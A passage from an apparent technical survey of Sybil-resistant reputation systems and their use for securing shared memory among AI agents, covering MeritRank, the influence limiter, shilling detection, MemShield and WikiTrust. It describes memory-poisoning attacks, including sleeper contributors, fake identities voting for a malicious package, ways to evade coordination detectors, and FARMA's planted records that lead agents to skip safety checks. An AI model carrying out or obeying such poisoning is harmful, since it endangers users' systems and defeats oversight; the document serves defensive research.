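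The choice of definition matters when agents vote, because a ranking can be Sybil-proof even if a weighted vote based on the same scores is not. Suppose that two honest agents, each with a score of 10, recommend package A, while the attacker and six fake identities, each with a score of 3, recommend package B. An agent that follows the highest-ranked contributor installs A, but one that adds up the scores installs B, by 21 to 20.

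The vote is safer if E computes a single flow to all of B's supporters together. The attacker's identities then share the capacity of one link, so B gets 3 in total, whether it has seven supporters or a thousand. The same rule can also reduce the weight of honest agents. If E knows A's two authors only through one colleague, and E's link to that colleague has a capacity of 10, the two authors together count for 10 instead of 20. A still wins, but by a smaller margin.

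The budget also has to apply at retrieval, or the attacker's notes could crowd out those for A. A system could limit how many retrieved notes come from contributors who depend on the same link.

Stannat and colleagues call a system resistant to the most serious Sybil attacks if the attacker's total score stays within some fixed multiple of what it earned through real work, however many identities it creates. This is a sensible standard for file sharing, because an attacker who wanted unlimited downloads would then have to provide unlimited uploads. It offers less protection for a shared memory, where an attacker may need to win only one vote to get a malicious package installed.

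### Random walks and decay

Tribler's researchers later turned to random walks like the one in EigenTrust, but starting from the peer doing the scoring. Stannat and Pouwelse (2019) ran an early test in *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems*, simulating 500 honest peers and 1,000 fake ones. On average, about 35% of the fake peers passed as honest, and about 30% of the honest peers looked fake. They concluded that the method was "not practically sybil resistant". The test was demanding because up to 500 links joined the honest peers to the fakes, including some directly from the peer doing the scoring.

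MeritRank aims only to limit how much fake participants can gain together, not to identify them. In the version described in *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022), each participant divides its trust among its links, so a thousand fake identities share the random walks that one would have received. Each walk also has a fixed probability α of ending at every step.

Suppose that α is 0.4 and that the attacker's identities link only to one another. After a walk reaches the attacker, the expected number of further visits to its identities is

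0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1.5.

Counting every visit, the whole group therefore scores at most 2.5 times what the attacker would score alone, however many identities it has and however it arranges them. The extra 1.5 comes from (1 − α)/α, which also limits a ring in EigenTrust. Random walks make the identities share a limited total score, although adding fake identities can raise that total somewhat. Raising α lowers the limit, but it also shortens the walks, so they reach fewer honest participants.

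MeritRank also penalizes participants that nearly all walks reach through the same intermediary, because walks would reach fake identities through the attacker in this way. It multiplies their scores by 1 − β, so if β is 0.5, the fakes' score falls from 1.5 to 0.75. An honest newcomer known to only one established participant could also lose half its score.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on almost three years of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that manages a cryptocurrency. They treated replies, likes and votes among 2,057 participants as feedback. They then simulated an attack in which one of the ten most reputable members added fake identities every week after an initial period. Ending walks early limited the attacker's gains, and random walks limited them more than maximum flow did. The penalty for depending on one intermediary reduced the gains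 further and distorted other participants' scores less than shorter walks did.

They also tried letting old feedback count for less, as many reputation systems do. This increased the attacker's gains, because it could keep creating identities with fresh feedback while honest participants' older feedback lost weight. Designers of a shared memory have good reasons to discount old evidence, since an agent may get worse after an update or be taken over by an attacker. But the MakerDAO results suggest that they should also limit how much recent feedback from new identities can count.

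In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) used MeritRank in Tribler and collected data on 27,259 peers over a year. The median peer had interacted with only one other peer. On average, a peer could rank between 600 and 1,000 others, which left most of the network unranked for any given peer. Like EigenTrust, the system reserves some connections for strangers.

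The same researchers tested fake identities in a simulation of the Bitcoin network, where up to 67% of participants were fake. When each fake vouched for only one participant, the attacker gained nothing. When the fakes also vouched for one another, the attacker and its fakes together ranked on average 12% higher than they deserved. That is a small gain for so many identities, but the simulation measured selfish behaviour, such as failing to pass on data, rather than sleeper attacks.

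### What an identity costs an AI agent

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that a reputation system can't do all of the following: assess any kind of contribution, work without a trusted party, and fully resist Sybil attacks. A company whose own agents share a memory doesn't need to work without a trusted party, because it can be that party. If it issues every agent's credentials, an outsider can take part only by compromising an existing agent or the system that issues the credentials.

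The company still has to decide what counts as a separate contributor. Many agents start helper agents for parts of a task. If each helper writes to the memory under its own name and gets the default weight of 0.5, one compromised agent can create the four extra voters from the package example without breaking into anything else. The company can prevent this by making helpers share the weight of the agent that started them. The compromised agent and its four helpers would then share a weight of 0.2, and package A would win by 1.8 to 0.2.

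An open registry is harder to protect. On ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry, anyone can register an agent for the price of a blockchain transaction. If a memory admits any registered agent and registration costs $1, the attacker in the package example would pay $4 for its four new identities, or $17 for the seventeen it needs when the default weight is 0.1. Either sum is trivial if the package steals valuable passwords, and the attacker can use the same identities to vote on other questions until someone notices.

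A higher fee would deter more attackers. At $100 per identity, the attack with seventeen identities would cost $1,700. But every honest newcomer would also pay $100, for a weight of only 0.1. The fee is a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, except that newcomers pay money instead of accepting poor treatment. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest newcomers, if someone could reliably decide which agents had misbehaved and should lose their deposits.

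The registry can't make an owner's agents share a budget without a record of which agents belong to that owner. A company that reads the registry's entries could instead measure trust from its own viewpoint, using one flow to all the supporters of an answer or random walks from its own agents. A thousand newly registered agents would then have no weight until the company, or someone it trusts, had dealt with at least one of them. Honest specialists that neither the company nor anyone it trusts had used would have no weight either, so the company would have to test some strangers' advice where a mistake would do little harm, for example in an isolated copy of its software with no real passwords.

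## Recommender systems: limiting and detecting fake raters

Online shops and film sites have long faced the problem of an open registry, because anyone can create an account and rate things. Their recommender systems use these ratings to predict what each user will like. Some sellers create fake accounts to promote their own products or demote a competitor's, which is called shilling. Researchers have tried limiting how much a new account can change a prediction until its ratings prove useful, and looking for groups of accounts that behave too much alike.

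### How a few fake profiles change a list

One common method predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of the most similar users, called neighbours:

predicted rating = user's average + weighted average of (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)

The weights are correlations between the user's past ratings and each neighbour's, much like the weights Credence gave to votes on files. If all of the user's neighbours are fake accounts that average 3.6 and rate a film 5, the prediction for a user who averages 3.5 is 3.5 + (5 − 3.6) = 4.9, whatever real viewers thought of it.

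Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how easily fake users could become neighbours. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the site MovieLens, chose 22 films to attack, and added between 25 and 100 fake users. Each fake user gave the target films the highest or lowest possible rating and rated every other film at random around that film's average. Many sites publish these averages, so the attack needs no inside knowledge.

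With 100 fakes, just over 1% of all accounts, the predicted ratings of the target films rose by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. Fakes that scattered their ratings around a single average for the whole site raised it to about 10. When the fakes were used to demote the target films, those films appeared 75% less often.

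Promoting target films was harder with a method that compares films instead of users, and the average number of them in its top 40 stayed below one. Burying films worked almost as well as before, with a fall of 71%. No attack increased the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attacks.

The fake raters gained influence by repeating opinions already on the site. If an agent's reputation rose whenever one of its entries proved correct, it could gain influence over a shared memory the same way, by copying well-known facts into new entries.

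### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 that gives no credit for repetition. The limiter works alongside an ordinary recommender and keeps a separate set of reputations for each target user, or for each group of users who receive the same recommendations.

Suppose that a prediction is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the target user will like an item. When someone rates the item, the recommender proposes a new prediction. The limiter moves only part of the way towards it, in proportion to the rater's reputation R:

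new prediction = old prediction + R × (proposed prediction − old prediction)

Later, the target user gives a verdict of 1 (liked it) or 0 (didn't). The error of a prediction is the square of its distance from that verdict, and the limiter updates the rater's reputation:

new R = R + R × (error of old prediction − error of proposed prediction)

Once R exceeds 1, the limiter accepts the whole proposed change and uses 1 in place of R as the multiplier in both formulas.

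For example, suppose a newcomer has a reputation of 0.0001 and their rating would move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The limiter moves it only to 0.50004. If the user likes the item, the error is 0.25 for the old prediction and 0.01 for the proposed 0.9, so the newcomer's reputation grows by 24%, to 0.000124. If the user dislikes it, the errors are 0.25 and 0.81, and the reputation falls to 0.000044. A rater who only repeats the current prediction doesn't change it, and their reputation stays the same.

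The limit on damage follows in two steps. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so one rating can cost a rater at most the whole of its reputation, which therefore never falls below zero. Also, the squared error curves upwards, so moving a fraction R of the way to a bad prediction adds at most R times the error that the full move would have added. That is exactly the amount the rater loses. A rating can therefore never do more damage than it costs in reputation. Adding this up over all items gives

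net damage ≤ starting reputation − final reputation ≤ starting reputation.

The net harm from many identities can't exceed the sum of their starting reputations. A thousand identities that each start with a reputation of 0.0001 can do at most 0.1 units of net harm, where one unit is the difference between a completely right prediction and a completely wrong one. This limit holds no matter how the identities time their ratings or how few honest raters there are. Resnick and Sami also show that raters maximize their influence by rating honestly.

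The limit applies to each target separately, so an attacker facing 10,000 users with separate reputations could do up to 1,000 units of harm in total. A company whose agents all act on the same recommendations could treat the agents as one target.

### What the limit costs

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny reputation as fakes. If every rating is as useful as the successful one in the example, a newcomer needs 43 of them to reach full influence. Those ratings could have removed about ten units of error, but the limiter leaves about nine of those units in place. To keep the limit at 0.1 against a million identities instead of a thousand, everyone would have to start at 0.0000001, and a newcomer would need 75 useful ratings.

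Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. If an algorithm limits the total damage from an attacker with n identities to c, then in the worst case it must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with log(n/c). Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of these guessers will have good records at first, and it takes many ratings to tell them from experts, so any system that limits the guessers' influence must also limit the experts'. Against an attacker with unlimited identities, a recommender would have to ignore everyone. This lost information is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick had found in their work on cheap pseudonyms.

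Algorithms that learn weights from outcomes usually count ignored good advice and accepted bad advice together. Resnick and Sami give priority to limiting the damage an attacker can do, reasoning that attackers won't bother if they can't achieve much. This seems a sensible priority for a shared memory that anyone can write to. Under their approach, the four new identities in the earlier package example would barely change the prediction for package B.

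The limiter offers less protection against a sleeper attack. A contributor that has removed one unit of error can later add one, and all errors count equally. An attacker could therefore write a few dozen useful notes about code formatting and then use the reputation to promote one malicious package. A system could instead scale errors by their consequences. If a bad installation counts as 1 and a bad formatting tip as 0.001, the attacker needs roughly a thousand times as many formatting notes, but an honest agent also needs that many to earn the same influence over installations.

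The limiter also needs timely outcomes, because the proof assumes that each rating is settled before the rater uses the same reputation again. If outcomes take a month and each of the thousand identities influences a hundred decisions in the meantime, the possible harm rises from 0.1 units to 10. The system could prevent this by setting aside part of a contributor's reputation for each unsettled entry. Some outcomes never arrive. If a false warning persuades every agent to avoid package A, no agent installs it, so the error goes undiscovered.

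Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that the limiter bases a rater's penalty only on the immediate change in a prediction, so an attacker might submit a rating that does little harm itself but causes the recommender to misinterpret later ones. They consider this a greater danger in recommender systems than in financial markets, because an attacker can work out how a well-known algorithm will respond.

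### Why fake profiles look alike

A system that can't wait for outcomes can look for signs that contributors are working together. Maze's collusion detectors used transfers and shared machines, but a recommender's ratings can also contain evidence. Lam and Riedl's fake raters all rated the same films, stayed close to the same averages and gave the targets the same extreme marks. Real users differ much more because they have seen different films and have different tastes.

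Early detectors learned from labelled examples of fake and real profiles. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) reported that these detectors needed a lot of training data and wrongly flagged many honest users, and proposed statistical methods that need no labelled examples. *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) developed this approach using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of data.

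In a table of ratings, those patterns are often shared tastes, such as liking horror films and disliking musicals. Most real users follow some of them. A fake profile made from averages and random noise reflects no particular taste, so it contributes little to any of the main patterns. The method measures each user's contribution and flags the users who contribute least. The operator has to specify how many users to flag, but rarely knows how many are fake.

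Attackers can evade detectors that look for similar profiles by making their fake profiles different from one another. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) describes attacks that do this and still change the recommendations. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) looks for the effect of an attack instead. The recommender represents each item as a list of numbers learned from the ratings, and the detector looks for suspicious shifts in those numbers. This can work even when the fake profiles differ, because an attack still has to shift the target item's numbers to succeed.

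### MemShield: coordination in agent memory

*MemShield* (2026), by Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, applies the search for coordination to agents. The system first checks each batch of entries that an agent retrieves by who wrote each entry, when, and in what context (such as a session), without using the text. In one test, an agent had to decide whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which normally contains corned beef. Of the four entries it retrieved, three gave the answer yes, and an attacker had written all three within four seconds in a single session. The fourth was an older, legitimate definition.

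| Signal | How MemShield calculates it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of writing | Share of pairs of entries written close together in time | 3 of 6 pairs, or 0.50 |
| Shared writers | 1 − (number of different writers ÷ number of entries) | 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Shared context | Largest share of entries with the same context tag | 3 of 4 entries, or 0.75 |

MemShield combines the signals into a score, giving the most weight to shared context and the least to shared writers. This batch scored 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flagged it without calling a language model. A separate coordination index averaged about 0.18 for clean batches and 0.74 for batches of coordinated poison.

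If the metadata doesn't trigger an alarm, a language model judges how likely each entry is to be malicious, and MemShield takes the highest of these probabilities as the batch's score. To choose a threshold, it first runs the judge on N clean batches and allows a fraction α of false alarms. A new clean batch from the same source is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones, so its chance of a false alarm is at most

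α + 1/(N + 1).

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit is 8.2%. The guarantee may fail if the memory's ordinary contents change after calibration.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested every combination of four language models, three retrieval systems and four sets of questions. The judge alone caught 38% of the poisoned batches on average. One model, Mistral-7B, gave such high probabilities to clean entries that the threshold rose to its maximum and the judge caught nothing. The metadata check caught 99%, both alone and combined with the judge.

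The false alarm rate averaged 9.6%. In the *MemShield* abstract, Deshmukh and Das put the results within the 8.2% limit, but the formula covers only the judge. The metadata check adds its own false alarms because its threshold is set so that 5% of clean batches exceed it.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report 67.8% fewer calls to the judge, but the saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata check flagged nearly all of them before they reached the judge. Under the published algorithm, the judge examines every batch that passes the metadata check, so in a memory with few poisoned entries, nearly all batches would reach the judge and the saving would shrink to around 5%.

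False alarms could also be more common in a working team's memory. An honest specialist that writes three notes in one session after finishing a task leaves the same metadata as the attacker in the sandwich example. If an agent retrieved those notes with one older entry, the batch would score 0.91 whatever the notes contained. MemShield's verdict also covers the whole batch, so an attacker might get honest entries flagged by surrounding them with obviously coordinated ones.

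MemShield caught fewer poisoned batches when attackers hid their coordination: 87% when they spread out the times of writing, 73% when they used several writers' names, and 47% when they disguised all three signals. It also caught 73% of batches in which only two entries were poisoned. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude single-entry attacks because there is nothing to compare the entry with. This leaves out attacks like the one in Ahn and Chang's experiments, where one stored transcript was often enough to mislead a team.

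### FARMA: planted entries that support one another

Some defences treat agreement among memory entries as a sign that they can be trusted. *A-MemGuard* describes a system that compares a retrieved memory with several related ones and flags it if the memories lead to conflicting reasoning. In the paper's own tests, the system reduced attack success rates by more than 95%. It relies on legitimate entries outnumbering poisoned ones.

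Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, designed an attack called FARMA to break that assumption. The attacker, who can write to an agent's memory, plants false records of the agent's past decisions suggesting that the agent has already completed a safety check. The attacker then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The false records eventually become the majority, so a genuine record that contradicts them looks like the exception.

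The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully with an empty memory and carelessly after the poisoning. They ran 50 trials in each setting. An agent that imported medical records skipped its checks every time with all three language models, and A-MemGuard made no difference. The attack was less effective when the agent could see other evidence. It succeeded in 52% of trials with a question-answering agent that could see two relevant passages, and in 48% with a shopping agent that could see three products. A-MemGuard lowered these rates only to 46% and 38%.

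Their own defence, SENTINEL, examines each entry before storing it. Among other things, it checks whether an entry claims more precedents than the memory contains. It cut the attack's success rate to zero for the medical and shopping agents and to 6% for the question-answering agent, and rejected none of 326 genuine records. But the researchers had based some of its warning signs on FARMA's wording, and when they reworded the attack to avoid those signs, SENTINEL gave little protection. They tested it only on single agents with their own memories, and think a shared memory might make the attack worse.

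FARMA's entries also carried labels that falsely named the agent as their source. MemShield's signals would be unreliable if attackers could falsify the recorded writer, time and context in the same way. The memory service should therefore record these details itself instead of accepting those supplied with an entry.

A-MemGuard treats agreement among notes as a reason to trust them, while MemShield treats it as suspicious if the notes also share writers, times or contexts. Either can be right, depending on whether the writers reached their conclusions independently. Five notes recommending the same package are five pieces of evidence if five agents each tested it, but only one if they all copy a single agent's claim. The text alone often doesn't show which happened, so a detector needs reliable records of where each note came from. Even those records won't expose an attacker who controls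 several apparently unrelated accounts.

A shared memory could combine the two approaches by using signs of coordination to set starting reputations. If a detector flagged a thousand contributors as possibly working together, the system could make them share a single starting reputation of 0.0001 instead of giving each its own. The most harm they could do would fall from 0.1 units to 0.0001. If the flag was wrong, useful contributions would still raise the group's influence, although more slowly, whereas deleting its notes would remove that influence. But one plausible note from an established account would still get through, because it resembles no other suspicious entry and the outcome is known only after an agent has installed the package.

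## WikiTrust: scoring Wikipedia text by the record of its authors

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the site keeps every past version of its articles. This history shows whether later editors kept or undid each change, so a reputation system can use it as feedback without asking anyone for ratings. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began developing one such system, WikiTrust, in 2007. It scored authors by how long their changes lasted, then used those scores to colour each word of an article by how much scrutiny that word had survived.

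### How authors earn reputation

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) treats an editor who leaves a change in place as voting for it, so two friends can't raise each other's scores just by exchanging compliments. An editor who wants to damage a rival's reputation has to undo the rival's work, and loses reputation if other people restore it.

The system first measures the distance d between two versions of an article, counting the words that an editor would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn one into the other. Suppose an author changes version a into version b, and a later editor saves version c. The quality of the author's edit is

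q = (d(a, c) − d(b, c)) / d(a, b).

The numerator is how much closer the edit brought the article to the later version, and the denominator is the size of the edit. q is 1 if the later editor keeps the whole change and −1 if the later editor undoes it. Replacing a word counts half as much as inserting or deleting one, so the author still gets some credit for text that someone reworded. For example, if the author adds ten words and the later editor swaps them for ten others, q is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5.

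In simplified form, the update rule is

change in reputation = k × size of edit × q × log(1 + later editor's reputation),

where k is a constant. The system applies the rule for several later versions of the article. In the 2007 version, reputations started at 0.1 and could rise to about 22,000. The logarithm makes a top editor's verdict count about 105 times as much as a newcomer's, but only about twice as much as that of an editor with a reputation of 100. Penalties were also larger than rewards. With the constants that Adler and de Alfaro chose, an editor who removed a new passage cost its author about five times the reputation that the same editor would have added by keeping it.

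Anonymous editors stayed at 0.1, and new accounts started there too, to discourage whitewashing.

### From authors to words

Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008), in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, used these reputations to give every word a trust value from 0 to 9, with authors' reputations on the same scale. Leaving out some refinements, each edit has two effects:

1. A new word gets 0.4 times its author's reputation.
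2. Any word whose trust t is below the editor's reputation r then moves a fifth of the way towards it, to t + 0.2 × (r − t). This includes words the editor has just written.

Suppose an author with a reputation of 5 adds the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains." An editor with a reputation of 8 then corrects a different paragraph. Finally, an anonymous editor, whose reputation is close to 0, changes 1932 to 1923.

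| After the edit | Date | "in" and "and" | "opened" and "carries" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author adds the sentence | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Second editor works elsewhere on the page | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Anonymous editor changes the date | 0 | 0 | 3.18 |

WikiTrust lowered trust at the edges of every change, so the words beside the new date lost trust. The effect faded over the next few words. Low-trust words appeared on an orange background, so readers could see where text had been deleted, even though a deletion left no new words to colour. The system also stored deleted text, so blanking a page didn't erase the trust its words had built up.

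Even an author with the highest reputation could give new text a trust of only about 5.5. The text could reach the top of the scale only if other reputable editors left it in place. This helps against a sleeper attack, because a good record gives an author's new text higher initial trust but not full trust.

### Tests on Wikipedia's history

Adler and de Alfaro computed reputations from the histories of the Italian and French Wikipedias, which contained about 714,000 and 4.8 million article versions, respectively. They chose the constants using the Italian data and checked them on the French. For each edit, they compared the author's reputation at the time with how long the change lasted, giving more weight to larger edits. They called an edit short-lived if its average q over the next three versions was −0.8 or below.

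Among registered users of the French Wikipedia, 5.7% of all edits were short-lived, compared with 23.9% of edits by authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale. Those low-reputation authors made 32.2% of the short-lived edits. With anonymous editors included, 48.9% of edits by low-reputation authors were short-lived, and these authors made 82.9% of all short-lived edits. Much of this improvement in predicting short-lived edits came just from knowing that an editor was anonymous.

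Counting an author's past edits worked nearly as well. Authors with low counts made 28.3% of the short-lived edits, and 21.6% of their edits were short-lived. Adler and de Alfaro argue that edit counts would stop working as well if Wikipedia used them to measure reputation, because people would make many pointless edits.

They also asked seven volunteers to rate 680 changes to the Italian Wikipedia. The volunteers judged 66% of the short-lived changes by low-reputation authors to be bad. Of the short-lived changes by other authors, they judged only 16% to be bad and 68% to be good. Editors often remove good text, for instance when newer events make it outdated. The published ratings cover only short-lived changes, so they don't show how many lasting changes were bad.

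The test of word-level trust used 1,000 English articles, each with at least 200 versions. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted in the next version, with little weight given to deletions by vandals. These words had a 33% chance of being deleted at the next edit, compared with 1.9% for words in general. Words with the highest trust had an expected lifespan 4.5 times that of words with no trust.

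Weighting by reputation mainly reduced false warnings. Adler and colleagues repeated the test with every editor given the same reputation, so that trust depended only on how many edits a word had survived. The chance that a low-trust word would be deleted at the next edit fell from 33% to 17.5%, although low-trust words made up slightly more of the deleted text (72.5%).

These results are good, but they show that past survival predicts future survival and don't measure accuracy. The researchers avoided testing accuracy directly because they considered "truth" poorly defined and laborious to judge. They also chose articles with long histories, where many people could have removed mistakes, so the results are weaker evidence about pages that few people edit.

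A later version, which Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues tested on six Wikipedias in *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration* (2010), still gave many honest contributors low scores. Authors in the bottom tenth of the reputation scale made 77% to 96% of the contributions that others reverted. But 42% to 57% of these authors' contributions survived, largely because the group included capable newcomers.

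### Fake accounts that undo or support one another

The original rule was easy to exploit. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) describes an attacker who deletes an article with one account and restores it with another. Later editors build on the restored text, so the second account gains reputation for repairing damage that its owner caused. The first account loses reputation, but the attacker can abandon it. The attacker can also do this less conspicuously by inserting nonsense with the first account and removing it with the second.

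Fake accounts can also support an edit. The main account adds text, the others make small changes around it, and each change counts as a vote to keep the text. If honest editors remove the text only after many versions, the removal falls outside the range of versions the system examines, so the main account keeps the reputation it gained.

Under Chatterjee and colleagues' first countermeasure, when the system judges an edit by comparing an earlier version with a later one, the author's reputation can't rise above that of whoever wrote either version. An attacker who restores a deleted page earns no reputation from a comparison with the empty version, because a disposable account with a low reputation wrote it, or from a comparison with the last honest version, because the text is the same. Fake supporters can't raise the main account's reputation above their own. The researchers proved that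 if all of an attacker's accounts have reputations below some level, none can rise above it unless they make changes that editors at or above that level would count as improvements.

On a new wiki, everyone starts with the lowest reputation, so the cap would keep anyone from rising. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore lifted it for edits that lasted a set time, one day in their tests, without a negative verdict. An attacker might try to avoid such a verdict by surrounding a bad edit with so many others that the system never compares it with an honest version, so the cap still applies to edits made during such a burst.

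An author could also try to earn more reputation by splitting one improvement into many large back-and-forth changes. Comparing each edit only with the version just before it would prevent this, but low-reputation accounts could then keep honest authors under the cap by editing just before them. The final algorithm compares each edit with both the preceding version and older ones, and takes the lower of the resulting quality scores.

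On 100,000 articles from the French Wikipedia, these protections barely affected accuracy. Authors with low reputations made 93.1% of the short-lived edits under both the original and the final algorithm, and the share of their edits that were short-lived fell only from 31.7% to 31.5%. The researchers didn't simulate any attacks, so the proofs are the only evidence that the protections work.

Those proofs require reputable editors to check every article at least once in each waiting period. Checking an article means reading it, deciding what the best version would be, and saving that version if it differs. *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration* says more simply that the content must have no "dark corner" hidden from other users.

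WikiTrust protected the trust scores of words separately. Editors couldn't raise a word's trust above their own reputation, and after raising it once, they couldn't raise it again until three other editors had. One account therefore couldn't make its own text look well reviewed by editing the page repeatedly. Four accounts with high reputations could still take turns raising a word's trust, so the defence relied on such accounts being hard to obtain.

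### What became of WikiTrust

Wikimedia staff were planning a trial of WikiTrust in 2009, according to *WikiTrust, Azerbaijan-Armenia edit wars* (Ross and Hiding, 2009). They wanted to show readers who had written each passage and to select good recent versions of articles for offline use. Erik Möller called the text colouring the most controversial part and said it would probably be off unless users turned it on. The trial had no fixed schedule, and a different system for reviewing edits had priority.

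WikiTrust's Firefox extension showed readers trust scores for words but hid authors' reputations, because the developers didn't want to change the social experience of contributing. They later regretted using the word "trust", which users took more literally than "reputation". In 2009, de Alfaro said the software "can only measure user agreement" (quoted in De Maesschalck, 2009, *Wikipedia may color unreliable text*).

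WikiTrust was also useful for finding vandalism. It came second in PAN's 2010 competition, *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2010* (2010), scoring 0.904 against the winner's 0.922, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adler, de Alfaro and other researchers (2011) then combined it with analysis of language and of when and where people made edits, and the combination outperformed all earlier methods. But WikiTrust seemed to be inactive by 2012, and its server was offline by 2017. A later project, WikiTrust 2.0, was meant to rewrite it in Python, because the original code had to analyse a whole Wikipedia at a time and few people could contribute to it.

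### When survival is evidence of quality

An entry's survival is informative only if later readers would probably have removed it had it been bad. Suppose that 10% of new entries are false, that readers never remove true ones, and that ten agents use each entry. If each agent has a 30% chance of noticing and removing a false entry, only 0.3% of the surviving entries will be false. If the chance is 1%, 9.1% will be false, barely less than the original 10%. A rule that rewards survival would raise the authors' reputations equally in both cases.

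Wikipedia has this problem to some extent. In the earlier example, suppose nobody notices the false date, and five editors, each with a reputation of 9, correct something elsewhere on the page. The date's trust rises from 0 to 6.05, even if none of them read it. WikiTrust's designers tried raising trust more for words in the paragraph that an editor had changed, but this didn't noticeably improve its predictions.

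The problem is likely to be worse in a shared memory. People who edit an article usually read at least part of it critically, but an agent often retrieves an entry to act on it, and Credence's data on sharing showed that use doesn't imply approval. If each use counted as a vote, a false entry that caused no visible trouble would raise its author's reputation. If the system also ranked entries by reputation, more agents would then retrieve that entry.

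Agents also need to be able to undo entries they find. If they could only add entries, a disputed entry would keep gaining credit for surviving. Letting every agent delete entries would solve this but also let a compromised agent remove good ones. WikiTrust could tolerate hostile deletions because it kept the old text and its trust scores, and a shared memory could likewise keep deleted entries and their scores.

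A safer rule would give credit only when an agent has checked an entry in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. GitHub's agents do something close to this when they compare an entry with the code it cites. Unchecked entries would keep their starting weight, however often agents used them. To meet Chatterjee and colleagues' condition in full, a store with 10,000 entries and a waiting period of one day would need at least 10,000 checks a day. A system could reduce the number of checks by withholding credit until a check takes place, instead of awarding it when the waiting period ends.

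WikiTrust's method of tracking authorship would also need to change. It matches exact words, so an editor who copies a passage within an article doesn't become its author, but an agent that summarised a note in new words would be treated as the author of the summary. Summarising could therefore launder a claim from a low-reputation agent by giving it the summariser's reputation.

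## SuperLocalMemory: a trust score for every agent that writes

WikiTrust judged authors by what later editors did with their text. Agents seldom edit one another's notes, so a shared memory needs other evidence of who is reliable. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and gives coding assistants and other AI tools a common memory. The program keeps a trust score for every agent, based on how the agent behaves, and stops agents with low scores from writing.

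### What the system records and scores

SuperLocalMemory stores four pieces of provenance with each entry: the agent that created it, the channel it came through (such as a command line), the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes with their times and the agents responsible. An investigator can therefore find everything a particular agent wrote. These records don't stop an agent from copying a claim from a hostile web page and storing it under its own name and trust score. TMA-NM, a system that ties permission to act to an entry's origin, is designed to prevent this.

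Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, and six signals can change it:

| Signal | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Low error rate | +0.02 |
| Verified recall of an entry | +0.015 |
| Consistent writes | +0.01 |
| Contradictory writes | −0.02 |
| Unusual burst of activity | −0.025 |
| Flagged content | −0.03 |

The system divides each change to an agent's trust score by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals the agent has already received. After 100 signals, a new one counts half as much as the first. An agent whose score is below 0.3 can't write or delete entries.

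Assuming scores can't rise above 1, a new agent that writes nothing but contradictory entries loses the right to write after about 42 of them. An agent with 100 earlier signals can write about 84 before losing it, and one with 1,000 can write about 461. An attacker can write even more contradictory entries by mixing in consistent ones, because two consistent writes cancel out one contradictory write.

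The signals can also penalise an honest agent for correcting a false entry, because the correction contradicts what the memory already contains. Other systems avoid this by checking whether an agent's answers were right, but that requires knowing the right answer.

In this version, the score only determines which agents may write. It doesn't affect the ranking of search results, so an entry from an agent with a score of 0.31 can rank as high as one from an agent with a score of 1.0. Bhardwaj lists trust-weighted ranking as future work.

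### The Beta reputation model

Bhardwaj describes the additive rule above but tests a different one, in which agents start at 0.667 and have to earn a higher score. The second rule is a form of the Beta reputation model, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online commerce. If an agent has r good results and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

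An agent with no history gets 0.5, and one with seven good results and one bad one gets 8/10, or 0.8. The model is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the agent's true reliability is given the evidence, and the score is the mean of that distribution. An agent with 79 good results and 19 bad ones also scores 0.8, but its curve is much narrower because there is more evidence.

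The added 1 and 2 in the formula represent a starting point that statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Bhardwaj's test starts from Beta(2,1), which amounts to giving every newcomer one good result in advance:

score = (2 + good results) / (3 + all results).

The additive rule gives a new agent full trust, while the Beta rule gives it less trust than an agent with a good record. Under either rule, a new identity starts well above 0.3 and can write immediately. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that participants couldn't change identities and left enforcement to some other mechanism. That assumption is more reasonable for a program on one person's computer, where the user chooses which tools to connect, than for an open registry.

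### The published test

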